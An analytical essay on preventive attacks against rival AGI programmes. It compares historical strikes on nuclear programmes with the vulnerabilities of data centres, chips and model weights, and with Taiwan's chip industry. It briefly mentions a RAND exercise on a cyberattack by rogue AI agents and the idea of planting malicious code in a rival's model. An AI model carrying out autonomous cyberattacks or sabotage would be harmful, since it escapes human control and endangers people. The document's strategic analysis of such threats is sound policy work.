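A rival could copy an AGI faster than the Soviet Union copied the atomic bomb. Soviet scientists had a stolen design for the American plutonium bomb, but they still needed uranium, reactors and processing plants, and took four years from Hiroshima to their first test. A state that stole an AGI's weights would need only the chips to run it. The leading state would therefore have less time to attack. It would also have less to gain, because destroying the rival's laboratories would achieve little if its spies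 could steal the weights again.

A country that leads in AGI might also build up its strength faster than the United States did. The United States had to make its bombs one at a time, and for three years it had too few for the war that some of its generals wanted. The owner of an AGI could run thousands of copies at once if it had the compute, so its power might peak during its monopoly, whereas American power peaked only after the monopoly ended. But everyone had seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima. Generals would have no such evidence about AGI and might not trust it to win a war.

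China would be a much more dangerous rival than Stalin's Soviet Union was before 1949 because it already has hundreds of nuclear weapons. An American government that attacked it to preserve an AGI monopoly would risk American cities, whereas Truman would mainly have risked European ones. Unless AGI could remove that threat, which Fearon doubts, this is a stronger reason for restraint than any Truman had.

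The moral objections to attacking an AI programme might be weaker, however. Preventive war in the 1940s meant destroying dozens of cities without warning, whereas an attack on an AI programme could begin with malicious code in a data centre and kill nobody. A president who would never have ordered the destruction of cities might well approve such an attack, especially if advisers said the rival would not find out who was responsible.

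## Sabotage, killings and air strikes against nuclear programmes

A government that wanted to stop a rival's AI programme without a full war could look to the record of attacks on nuclear programmes. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, counts more than a dozen attacks by the early 2010s on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most came during wars that were already under way. From 1942 to 1944, for example, the Allies sent commandos, bombers and saboteurs against a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. The plant lost a few months' production because of one bombing raid. The Allies were already fighting Germany, so they did not have to worry about starting a war. The cases below are closer to an attack over AGI, because the two sides were not openly fighting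 each other or had only clashed at a border.

| Target | Attack | Estimated delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | American air strikes or Taiwanese saboteurs (considered only) | Perhaps four or five years, had it gone ahead | Tested its first bomb in October 1964 |
| China, 1969 | Soviet strike (threatened only) | None | Put its nuclear forces on alert, then agreed to talks |
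| Iraq, 1981 | Israeli air strike on the Osirak reactor | Disputed | Began a secret weapons programme |
| Syria, 2007 | Israeli air strike on the al-Kibar reactor | Apparently permanent | Cleared the site and did not retaliate |
| Iran, to 2010 | Stuxnet, a computer worm | From almost nothing to two years | Replaced its centrifuges and added more |
| Iran, 2010–2020 | Killing of five scientists | Unknown | After the last killing, enriched uranium further and limited inspections |
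| Iran, June 2025 | Israeli and American air strikes | From a few months to two years | Fired missiles and kept inspectors out of the bombed sites |

### Plans against China's bomb

One of President John F. Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to show that his government considered ways to prevent one. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff completed a study of how to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. The options ranged from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on Chinese weapons facilities, as Burr and Richelson (2001) note in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*. Kennedy also hoped that the Soviet Union, which had fallen out with China, would join in action against the Chinese programme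 or at least not interfere, but Moscow refused.

Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, wrote the first detailed analysis of what an attack would achieve, in a secret study that he finished in April 1964. He thought American bombers would need too many missions to destroy the targets completely, Taiwan's air force was too weak to do it, and the United States had no suitable agents inside China. A team of 100 Taiwanese saboteurs, dropped by air, might do great damage but could not wreck a whole plant. He expected even a successful attack to delay China's programme by only four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

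Johnson had already questioned in 1963 whether an attack was necessary. He argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could strike China but China could not strike back at American territory. In terms of Fearon's model, he expected the shift in power to be too small to justify a war.

On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers recommended letting China's nuclear test go ahead rather than launching an unprovoked attack, and he agreed. Burr and Richelson think he mainly wanted to avoid a war with China, as he did in Vietnam, though an election was also weeks away. Johnson still allowed another approach to the Soviet Union, whose ambassador showed no interest.

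An attack might well have missed its most important target. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium and believed that the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was behind schedule, but Lanzhou had been producing highly enriched uranium since January. Sabotaging only the supposed plutonium reactor at Baotou would have left the source of the bomb's fuel untouched. In late August the CIA expected no test before the end of the year, but China exploded its bomb on 16 October. China did not then become the aggressor Kennedy had feared, and Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good.

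Five years later, the Soviet Union threatened China's programme. Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in March 1969, and over the following months Moscow mixed offers of talks with hints of a nuclear strike on China's nuclear facilities, according to CNA, an American research organisation. A KGB officer asked how the United States would react to such a strike, according to a National Security Archive account quoted by National Review. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) reports that these soundings persuaded Chinese leaders that the threat was real. By October they had left Beijing and put the country's nuclear forces on full alert, the only time China has done so.

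Border talks that month ended the crisis. Historians do not know whether Moscow meant to attack. Its threats helped persuade China to negotiate, but they did not slow the Chinese nuclear programme. China had few nuclear weapons in 1969, but a Soviet general could hardly have promised that a strike would destroy them all.

### Osirak and al-Kibar

Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor in Iraq, in June 1981 to stop Iraq from using it to make plutonium for weapons. The raid destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was then fighting Iran and did not retaliate against Israel, although it fired missiles at Israel's nuclear centre at Dimona ten years later, during the Gulf War.

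Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses new Iraqi sources to argue that the raid had mixed effects and increased the danger in the long run, though many people had for years regarded it as a model of successful prevention. Before the attack Iraq had no real weapons programme. According to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, she found that its nuclear work was drifting and that the reactor was poorly suited to making bombs. Her *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, for the Belfer Center, describes Osirak as a way for Iraq to gain know-how that it might later use in a better reactor without inspectors. After the attack Saddam Hussein began a secret effort to build a bomb and, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, committed himself to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Iraq's main nuclear site. By 1991,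 in Braut-Hegghammer's judgement, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

Defenders of the raid can reasonably reply that Iraq lost its reactor and that France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards. Iraq had to enrich uranium instead, which Braut-Hegghammer agrees was harder and slower, and the secret programme was very inefficient. After ten years Iraq had made very little enriched uranium and no bomb. Saddam was at war with a larger neighbour, so he might have decided to build a bomb even without the raid. With Osirak running, he would then have had a trained staff and a source of plutonium.

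Neither side can show what Iraq would have done without the raid. The new sources are good evidence that the attack made Saddam more determined, but much weaker evidence that it brought him closer to a bomb. The raid also made his programme harder to detect. During the Gulf War, American bombers missed several nuclear facilities because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. UN inspectors found and dismantled much of what remained.

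Syria's programme ended in September 2007, when Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert. Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the US Air Force could do so easily, but he feared "severe blowback" from an attack without warning or an announced justification. Israel acted alone and did not publicly admit the attack until 2018. Its silence made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. Syria bulldozed the ruins, and few foreign leaders complained.

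As far as anyone knows, Syria never rebuilt the reactor, and the civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding very difficult. The attack succeeded partly because Syria had put nearly everything into one building and relied on a foreign supplier. Al-Kibar was therefore a poor guide to what would happen in Iran, which had several sites and could make its own equipment.

### Stuxnet

Iran enriched uranium at Natanz in thousands of centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin fast enough to separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. Stuxnet, a malicious program, made some of them spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most experts think the United States and Israel wrote it, though neither government has officially admitted this. American officials hoped to slow Iran's nuclear programme and to persuade Israel that it did not need to bomb Natanz.

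The method worked for a while because nobody at Natanz knew about it. Iran's centrifuges broke down often anyway, so its engineers could blame bad parts or each other. But the software spread to computers outside the plant, and a security company in Belarus found it in June 2010. Over the following months, researchers elsewhere worked out what it was for.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that studies Iran's programme, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed. Estimates of the delay vary widely. Some American officials told the *New York Times* that Stuxnet had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, then at King's College London, argued in 2013 that it had little effect, since Iran's output of enriched uranium kept growing, and that it may even have helped Iran by exposing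 weaknesses in its plant. The officials had an obvious interest in claiming a long delay. But Iran might have expanded faster without the sabotage, so growing output does not prove that there was no delay. A delay of some months seems more likely than one of two years.

Iran responded to Stuxnet by replacing the damaged machines, improving its security and building up its own forces for cyberattacks, but it did not go to war. American officials blamed Iran for cyberattacks in 2012 on American banks and on the Saudi oil company Aramco, which lost the use of about 30,000 computers. Iran had other quarrels with both countries, so these attacks may not have been retaliation for Stuxnet. Stuxnet gained a little time with much less risk of war than an air raid, but it could not be used in the same way again once the Iranians knew what to look for.

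### The killings of Iranian scientists

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four Iranian scientists and engineers in Tehran, three with bombs and one with a gun. In November 2020, attackers used a remotely operated machine gun to kill Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had run Iran's nuclear weapons research before 2003. Iran blamed Israel each time, and most outside experts agree. The killers apparently wanted to remove people whose knowledge was hard to replace and to frighten others away from the work.

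No one has produced a convincing estimate of how long the killings of scientists delayed Iran's nuclear programme. The earlier killings overlapped with Stuxnet and economic sanctions, so their separate effect is hard to isolate. By 2010 Iran also had many people who knew how to enrich uranium. Fereydoon Abbasi survived an attack in November 2010 and within months became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Israel killed him and more than a dozen other nuclear scientists in June 2025, but enough experts remained for the organisation's current head to promise to rebuild the programme.

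Fakhrizadeh's death strengthened Iranian hardliners' case for expanding the nuclear programme. Within days, parliament passed a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20 percent, and to restrict inspections if Iran did not get relief from sanctions. Iran began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021. That April, after an explosion at Natanz that it also blamed on Israel, it began enriching to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. The attacks were only part of the cause, because Iran had already begun breaking the limits of its 2015 nuclear agreement after the United States left it in 2018. But the agreement had restrained Iran more than any of the attacks did. Under it, Iran gave up nearly all its enriched uranium and accepted limits that would have kept it about a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

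### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, air defences and military leaders. The United States joined on 22 June, attacking Natanz, Isfahan and the enrichment plant deep inside a mountain at Fordow. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that it dropped 14 very large ground-penetrating bombs. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar. By the time of a ceasefire on 24 June, about 30 people had died in Israel and, by Iran's count, more than 1,000 in Iran.

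President Donald Trump announced that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, which soon leaked, estimated that they had delayed it by only a few months. In July the Pentagon estimated a delay of up to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months, while the Institute for Science and International Security judged that Israel and the United States had effectively destroyed Iran's enrichment programme.

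These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Rebuilding a whole enrichment industry could take years, but making one bomb might take much less time if Iran could recover its existing uranium and still had a few hundred working centrifuges at a hidden site. Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the bombing started, according to an IAEA report cited in EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). That would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, by the agency's rule of thumb.

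The Washington Institute correctly warned before the attack that some of Iran's nuclear capability would probably survive, because the important sites were scattered and some lay deep underground. Much of the uranium may be under rubble, but nobody outside Iran can check. Iran had told the IAEA on 12 June about another enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the attack stopped an inspection planned for the next day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

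The pause lasted eight months. On 28 February 2026 a second and larger war began, and the attackers again hit nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). War on the Rocks points out that the campaign ended nuclear talks in Geneva and that Trump openly urged Iranians to take over their government. The nuclear programme was not the only reason for the war, but the second attack would have been harder to justify if the first had settled the nuclear question.

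By late 2026 Iran's three known working enrichment plants had been destroyed or badly damaged, and the IAEA still could not account for the country's most enriched uranium. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, an undamaged power station. Iran had argued in September that nobody could expect normal inspections during continuing aggression, according to *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (Press TV, 2026). *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (Press TV, 2026) reports that in early December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said Iranian expertise would be enough to rebuild the damaged sites and that the country's leader had not authorised talks. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state and has reason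 to make the programme sound resilient. Still, Iran has not publicly given up enrichment after two wars, and its enemies know less about its uranium than they did before the first war.

### When states attack and whether it works

Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began collecting such cases after the Syrian raid. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2009), they compare attacks and serious plans to attack between 1941 and 2000. They find that states attack when they feel highly threatened by the prospect of a particular rival getting the bomb, especially when the two have fought before. They also find that authoritarian states are more likely to be targeted than democracies. Other researchers reran the data and code behind the 2010 version of the study and got the same estimate for the effect of past fighting. This confirms the calculation, but the estimate still rests on a small number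 of cases.

More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps find no sign that fear of retaliation or foreign condemnation generally deters attackers. This is hard to reconcile with some of the best-documented decisions, including Lyndon Johnson's decision not to bomb China in 1964. Fuhrmann thinks the likely military consequences helped to dissuade the United States from that attack and from bombing North Korea in 1994, and that India called off a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly for fear of condemnation. Such fears may matter a great deal in particular cases without showing up clearly across all of them. The study also covers targets without nuclear weapons, whose ability to retaliate was limited.

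In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps argued in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, because Iran and Israel had never fought each other directly. The two countries exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024, and Israel attacked the nuclear sites in 2025. This sequence fits their theory that direct fighting makes such an attack more likely, but it fits their forecast less well. They also doubted that bombing would work, because Iran had spread out its facilities, probably had some secret ones, and could rebuild without foreign help.

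Their second study looked at the results of 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks did worse, often because the bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. The attacks that gained time came well before the target was close to a bomb, when they were hardest to justify legally. But an attacker who waits for better evidence gives the target time to disperse its facilities, move them underground and train more people.

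Braut-Hegghammer expects a state's response to an attack to depend on how advanced its nuclear programme is. A state with little nuclear industry may decide that starting again is too expensive, as Syria perhaps did. A state that can already make its own nuclear fuel may try harder to build a bomb, because it has less to rebuild and a new reason to want protection. It is not known whether Iran is now doing this, and the loss of inspections makes it difficult to find out.

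So far, covert attacks have carried less risk of war than bombing. Stuxnet and the killings delayed Iran's programme by an uncertain amount and led to retaliation that both sides could contain. Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria also stayed limited, but those countries had one main target each and were poorly placed to retaliate. Open attacks on Iran led to a 12-day war and then a longer one.

Nearly all the targets lacked nuclear weapons. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona, in nuclear-armed Israel, in 1991, but it did so during a war and the missiles missed. The Soviet Union considered attacking a nuclear-armed China in 1969 but did not. If the United States or China bombed the other's AI programme in peacetime, it would risk nuclear retaliation from the country it attacked, a risk that neither Israel in 1981 nor Kennedy's planners in 1963 had to face.

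## Could force stop a rival's AI development?

Osirak and al-Kibar were single sites, and neither Iraq nor Syria could easily replace what it lost there. The American and Chinese AI industries are spread across many sites, and some of their most valuable assets are files and know-how that could survive a bombing. Even a government willing to risk nuclear retaliation could not be sure how much time an attack would gain.

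### What an AI programme depends on

Advanced AI requires data centres, electricity, chips, model weights and researchers. An attacker could target any of these, but some are much easier to find than others, and the victim could replace some of them quickly.

| Dependency | Visibility | United States | China | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | High for the largest | Many very large sites | Less compute, in smaller sites | One to four years to build |
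| Power supply | High | Many sites near major grid connections | Large sites visible from space | Depends on the damage |
| Chip factories | High | Depends mainly on Taiwan | Small domestic output, plus imports and smuggling | Years |
| Model weights | Very low | Secret, but easy to copy | Some secret, many published | Almost immediate if a copy survives |
| Researchers | Moderate | Mostly at a few companies | Mostly at a few companies | Years to train, though others share their knowledge |

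Data centres are the easiest of these to study from outside. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track 99 AI data centres, most of them in the United States. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The five largest sites, all American, have about 28 percent of the 99 centres' total power capacity, so an attacker who destroyed all five would leave most of that capacity intact.

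China has much less AI compute to lose than the United States and would find it harder to replace. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about one-eighteenth of the computing power of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks the site's construction building by building and uses traces of moving fans in satellite images to judge which cooling towers are running.

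Smaller sites are harder to find. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) counts 633 large data centres in China in 2023, though many probably did little AI work. Epoch's middle estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, and their owners have strong reason to hide them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without a good estimate of the total, Washington cannot know how China is using its compute.

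Satellite images also cannot show which data centre is training the model an attacker wants to stop. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that one site can run many jobs at once or serve several customers. An attacker might therefore destroy a billion dollars' worth of chips that were answering office workers' questions instead of training that model.

Rebuilding data centers takes a long time by the standards of an AI race. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, while GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years. But the victim could move its work elsewhere in the meantime. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* found that the leading AI companies were using less than half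 of the world's AI compute, so the American government could try to reassign some of the rest in an emergency. China has less to reassign, and Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A shortage of advanced memory is limiting Huawei's production.

An attack on the power supply could stop a data centre without destroying its chips. But if the site shares the public grid, the attack might also cut power to homes and hospitals, and the victim would probably see it as an attack on the whole country. Destroying a chip factory would take longer to have an effect, because the chips it had already made would still work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so the most important factories for the American programme are outside the United States.

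A model's weights are almost impossible to destroy from outside, since the attacker would have to find every copy. The algorithms are even harder to remove, because many people know them. Killing researchers would slow a programme if a few of them knew something that nobody had written down, but Iran kept enriching uranium after losing many of its scientists. As AI does more of the research itself, losing people will probably slow a company less and losing compute will slow it more.

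China has more reason to attack because it is behind, but the US programme is a larger target and could recover faster. China's programme would be easier to set back, but the United States has less reason to try while it leads, unless it wants to preserve a monopoly on AGI.

### Types of preventive action

Karl Mueller began classifying the ways a state might undermine a rival's AI programme in *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In his later chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he distinguishes attacks by their target, their means, how extreme they are, and how easily the victim can tell who attacked.

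A government could attack a rival's data centre by corrupting a training run with malicious code, paying someone to damage the building or hitting it with a missile. The victim would respond differently to each. Severity also depends on more than physical damage. Killing one well-known scientist might cause more outrage than wrecking a billion dollars' worth of equipment.

Oscar Delaney, writing for IAPS, ranks the options from cyberattacks at the bottom, through deniable sabotage, assassinations and conventional missile strikes, to nuclear weapons at the top. He thinks China would be much less likely to use the options near the top and would probably start near the bottom, which would leave time to negotiate. This assumes the United States would recognise the early attacks as a warning. It might instead mistake them for accidents and miss the warning, or mistake them for preparations for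 war and escalate first.

### The attacks on Gulf data centres in 2026

Until 2026 there was little evidence of what a military attack would do to a large commercial data centre. On 1 March, soon after the United States began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone damaged an Amazon site in Bahrain when it landed nearby. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* describes this as possibly the first time anyone had targeted such facilities in a war.

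The drones damaged the buildings but did not flatten them. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from putting out fires, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Banking and payment services failed (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). Cloud companies normally guard against failures by running services at several sites, so that one can take over from another. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that this protection failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

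Iran attacked again over the following weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* dates the last reported strike to early April. On 30 April, Amazon said its Emirati and Bahraini regions still could not support customers' applications. Full recovery could take nearly half a year, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

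These attacks are good evidence that a few drones can put a data centre out of action for months. They are much weaker evidence that force could stop an AI programme. The sites provided general cloud services, and Amazon could encourage customers to move their workloads to other parts of the world. The sites were also within easy reach of Iran, whereas Memphis is thousands of miles from China. Iran was already at war with the United States, so the attacks do not show how a nuclear power would respond to a similar attack in peacetime.

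The American Security Project warns in *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) that U.S. data centres are becoming more valuable targets for physical attack, and asks Congress to update their security.

### How much time an attack could gain

MAIM, the proposal for states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, depends on large AI projects being easy to disrupt and hard to protect. This assumption has some merit, because a defender must protect power, cooling, software and staff at every important site, while an attacker can look for one weak point. Delaney notes that compute is currently very centralised and relatively easy to destroy.

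In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker might need to hit that many to cripple a country's whole AI industry, but it could delay one company's training run by hitting far fewer.

Suppose a company plans to train a model for six months at ten equal sites, which amounts to 60 site-months of work. If an attack disables four sites on the first day, the other six need ten months to finish, a delay of four months. If the attack has a 60 percent chance of working and otherwise achieves nothing, the expected delay is 2.4 months.

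The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as the table shows. In each case the attack has a 60 percent chance of success, and the company keeps a safe copy of the partly trained model.

| Attack | Length of training | Delay if it succeeds | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disables four sites at the start | 10 months | 4 months | 2.4 months |
| Disables four sites at the start, repaired after six months | 8.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.4 months |
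| Disables four sites halfway through | 8 months | 2 months | 1.2 months |
| Disables seven sites at the start | 20 months | 14 months | 8.4 months |

The delay grows faster than the number of sites destroyed, because the remaining sites have to do all the work. A small attack could therefore be a poor choice, since it might provoke about as much anger as a large one but cause only a small fraction of the delay.

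Waiting for better evidence also reduces how long an attack can delay the rival. An attack halfway through training causes only half as much delay as one at the start, since the victim keeps the progress it has already made. An attack after training has ended would not delay that model, though it would leave the owner with fewer chips to run it on.

The attacker then has to compare the delay with the rival's lead. If China were six months behind, the successful attack in the first row would still leave it two months behind. If the United States retaliated by delaying China's programme by four months, the gap would return to six months. A failed attack would leave the gap unchanged and still give the United States a reason to retaliate.

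Mueller warns that a state that was losing badly could be willing to sacrifice some of its own AI industry to damage a rival's more valuable one, so a threat to retaliate only against data centres might not deter it. The United States would then have to threaten a worse response, which it might be reluctant to carry out.

The risk of war could outweigh all of this. If the attack had a 5 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, the attacker would be accepting about a 2 percent chance of nuclear war for each month of expected delay. No one knows the real probability, but to justify attacking, a government would need to believe either that it was tiny or that the delay would decide its future.

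The calculation also assumes that the rival has only one AI company, but the United States has several. If the second-best American company were two months behind the best, China would delay the United States by only two months even if it stopped the best company completely. To gain more time, China would have to attack several companies, each with its own data centres and suppliers. Destroying shared cloud sites could hurt more than one of them, but it would also disrupt ordinary businesses and look more like an attack on the American economy.

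But in a takeoff lasting a year or less, a four-month delay might give a follower time to steal the weights or negotiate. An attacker could also strike repeatedly, as Israel did in Iran, although each attack would encourage the victim to hide and disperse what remained.

Delaney gives the attacker better odds than these figures suggest. He estimates about a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months if China expected an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. In the example above, a six-month delay would require disabling half the sites at the start. That is possible, but it is hard to see how China could do it by conventional means and keep the conflict small.

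### The problem of attribution

Mueller thinks no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously. American sensors would probably trace the attack, and very few states have the means to carry one out. Cyberattacks and sabotage are easier to deny, so a threat of retaliation is less likely to deter them.

A victim might not know it had been attacked. Training runs can fail because of faulty chips or software errors, so a company might spend weeks looking for a mistake of its own. This uncertainty would help an attacker who only wanted to cause delay, but not one who wanted to pressure the rival into stopping, because a government cannot give in to a demand it does not know about.

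The victim could also blame the wrong state. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot otherwise compete. If Russian sabotage damaged an American project during a dispute with China, American officials might well suspect China first, and they might not believe its denials.

By 2026 officials also had to consider that an attack might not come from any state. Predd and colleagues describe a RAND exercise in which participants playing the president's senior advisers had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to identify the source, because that would shape how other countries responded.

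Better attribution would help deter covert attacks, and Mueller recommends investing in it. Even then, a president might have to choose between retaliating on secret evidence and appearing to tolerate sabotage, because intelligence agencies rarely have proof that they can publish without revealing how they got it.

### Why covert action may be too weak and open action too dangerous

Mueller expects attacks small enough to hide to have limited effects. Stuxnet fits this pattern, since it probably set back Iran's uranium enrichment by some months and then became public. AI companies may recover from such sabotage faster than a uranium plant, because they can restore a saved copy of a model and resume from there.

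A cyberattack could do more lasting harm if it made the victim doubt its own AI. Delaney points out that China might insert malicious code into an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The American armed forces might then refuse to use the model for anything important. A false claim would take China almost no effort, but China would give up its anonymity by making it. The Americans would also have reason to suspect a bluff, and they could test the model or train another.

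Open attacks could destroy far more than covert ones. Mueller thinks that crippling the American AI industry by force would take more than a few nearly bloodless strikes, and that the risk of nuclear retaliation should do much to discourage an attack on that scale. He thinks the same is largely true of China, despite its smaller nuclear arsenal. A missile aimed at a data centre might also alarm a government that could not tell before impact whether the warhead was nuclear.

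There must be some level of attack below which neither country would consider a nuclear response, but the attacker cannot know in advance where that level is, and the victim may not know either. A government that found covert sabotage too weak might try gradually larger attacks until it passed a threshold its rival had never defined.

AI could make covert attacks more powerful, but the state most anxious to stop a rival would usually have the weaker AI. The rival would have better tools for finding intruders and repairing the damage.

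If the two countries were already at war and firing missiles at each other, an attack on a data centre would add less to the danger, and neither side would have much need to hide its role. Delaney thinks fighting over Taiwan would make Chinese attacks on AI sites in the United States seem less outlandish.

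## Taiwan's chip industry as a cause of war or a protection against it

China could also slow American AI without attacking anything in the United States. American companies get most of their AI chips from Taiwan, a self-governing island of 23 million people that China claims as its territory. A Chinese blockade or invasion would stop the supply. But many people in Taiwan and elsewhere have long believed that the world's need for these chips protects the island from attack.

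### Who makes the chips and who buys them

Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the advanced logic chips that AI requires, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Other estimates are lower because they count older chips as advanced. Taiwan had 68 percent of world capacity for chips of the 16-nanometre generation and newer, but 80 percent for chips that need the most advanced printing machines, according to older figures cited in van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*. The best AI chips of 2026 belong to still newer generations, so the 90 percent estimate is more relevant here.

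Taiwan's main chipmaker, TSMC, sells mostly to American customers. In the last quarter of 2025, customers in North America provided 74 percent of its revenue and customers in China provided 9 percent, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026). Nvidia alone provided 19 percent of 2025 revenue and reportedly replaced Apple as the largest customer, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2025 Overseas Split* (2026). AI has also become a larger part of the business. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, grew from 55 percent of revenue at the end of 2025 to 68 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the company's October earnings call.

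TSMC has made 4-nanometre chips in Arizona since late 2024. It has built a second plant there, which should start making 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027, and has begun building a third. In July 2026 it raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). But it plans to build 13 new plants in Taiwan over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad.

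China's factories are further behind. TSMC's plants in Nanjing and Shanghai focus on 16- and 28-nanometre chips, which are too old for leading AI work. Chinese companies can make newer chips, but slowly and without the best lithography machines, because the Dutch government does not let the manufacturer, ASML, sell them to Chinese companies. That is one reason Huawei produces far less AI compute than Nvidia.

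Nobody knows how long it would take to replace Taiwan's output. TSMC needed more than three years to get from breaking ground in Arizona to volume production, even with its Taiwanese engineers and suppliers available to help. It says it now takes five to seven years to develop a new generation of chips, build the plants and reach volume production. Samsung, Intel and other companies would not start from nothing. But by SemiAnalysis's count, 87 percent of TSMC's staff work in Taiwan, and a war might trap or kill many of them. The Stimson Center thinks the United States would probably need decades to match Taiwan's advantages.

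### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in 2000, when Taiwan's factories mattered mainly for personal computers. The idea is that the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects the island in two ways. An attack would damage China's economy, because Chinese factories use huge numbers of Taiwanese chips in the phones and computers they export. It would also threaten other countries' chip supplies, giving them a reason to defend Taiwan.

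Taiwan's government encourages the second belief. AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026) describes how the government used a September trade show to present the island as a reliable, democratic supplier for the AI revolution and to offer friendly countries a share of the benefits.

The best-known estimate of what a war would cost comes from Bloomberg Economics, which modelled two scenarios in January 2024: a war that drew in the United States, and a blockade without a wider war. The table gives the estimated loss of output in the first year of each.

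| Economy | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.2% |
| China | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| World | 10.2% | 5% |

In the war scenario, the world would lose about $10 trillion. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting sanctions or the effects on other industries. Neither estimate can be very precise, since no comparable war has happened. Both predate most of the boom in AI investment, so they may be too low for the United States.

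In both of Bloomberg's scenarios, China would lose more than twice as large a share of its output as the United States, which supports the first part of the shield argument. But much of China's loss would come from sanctions and interrupted trade, which would follow an attack even if Taiwan made no chips.

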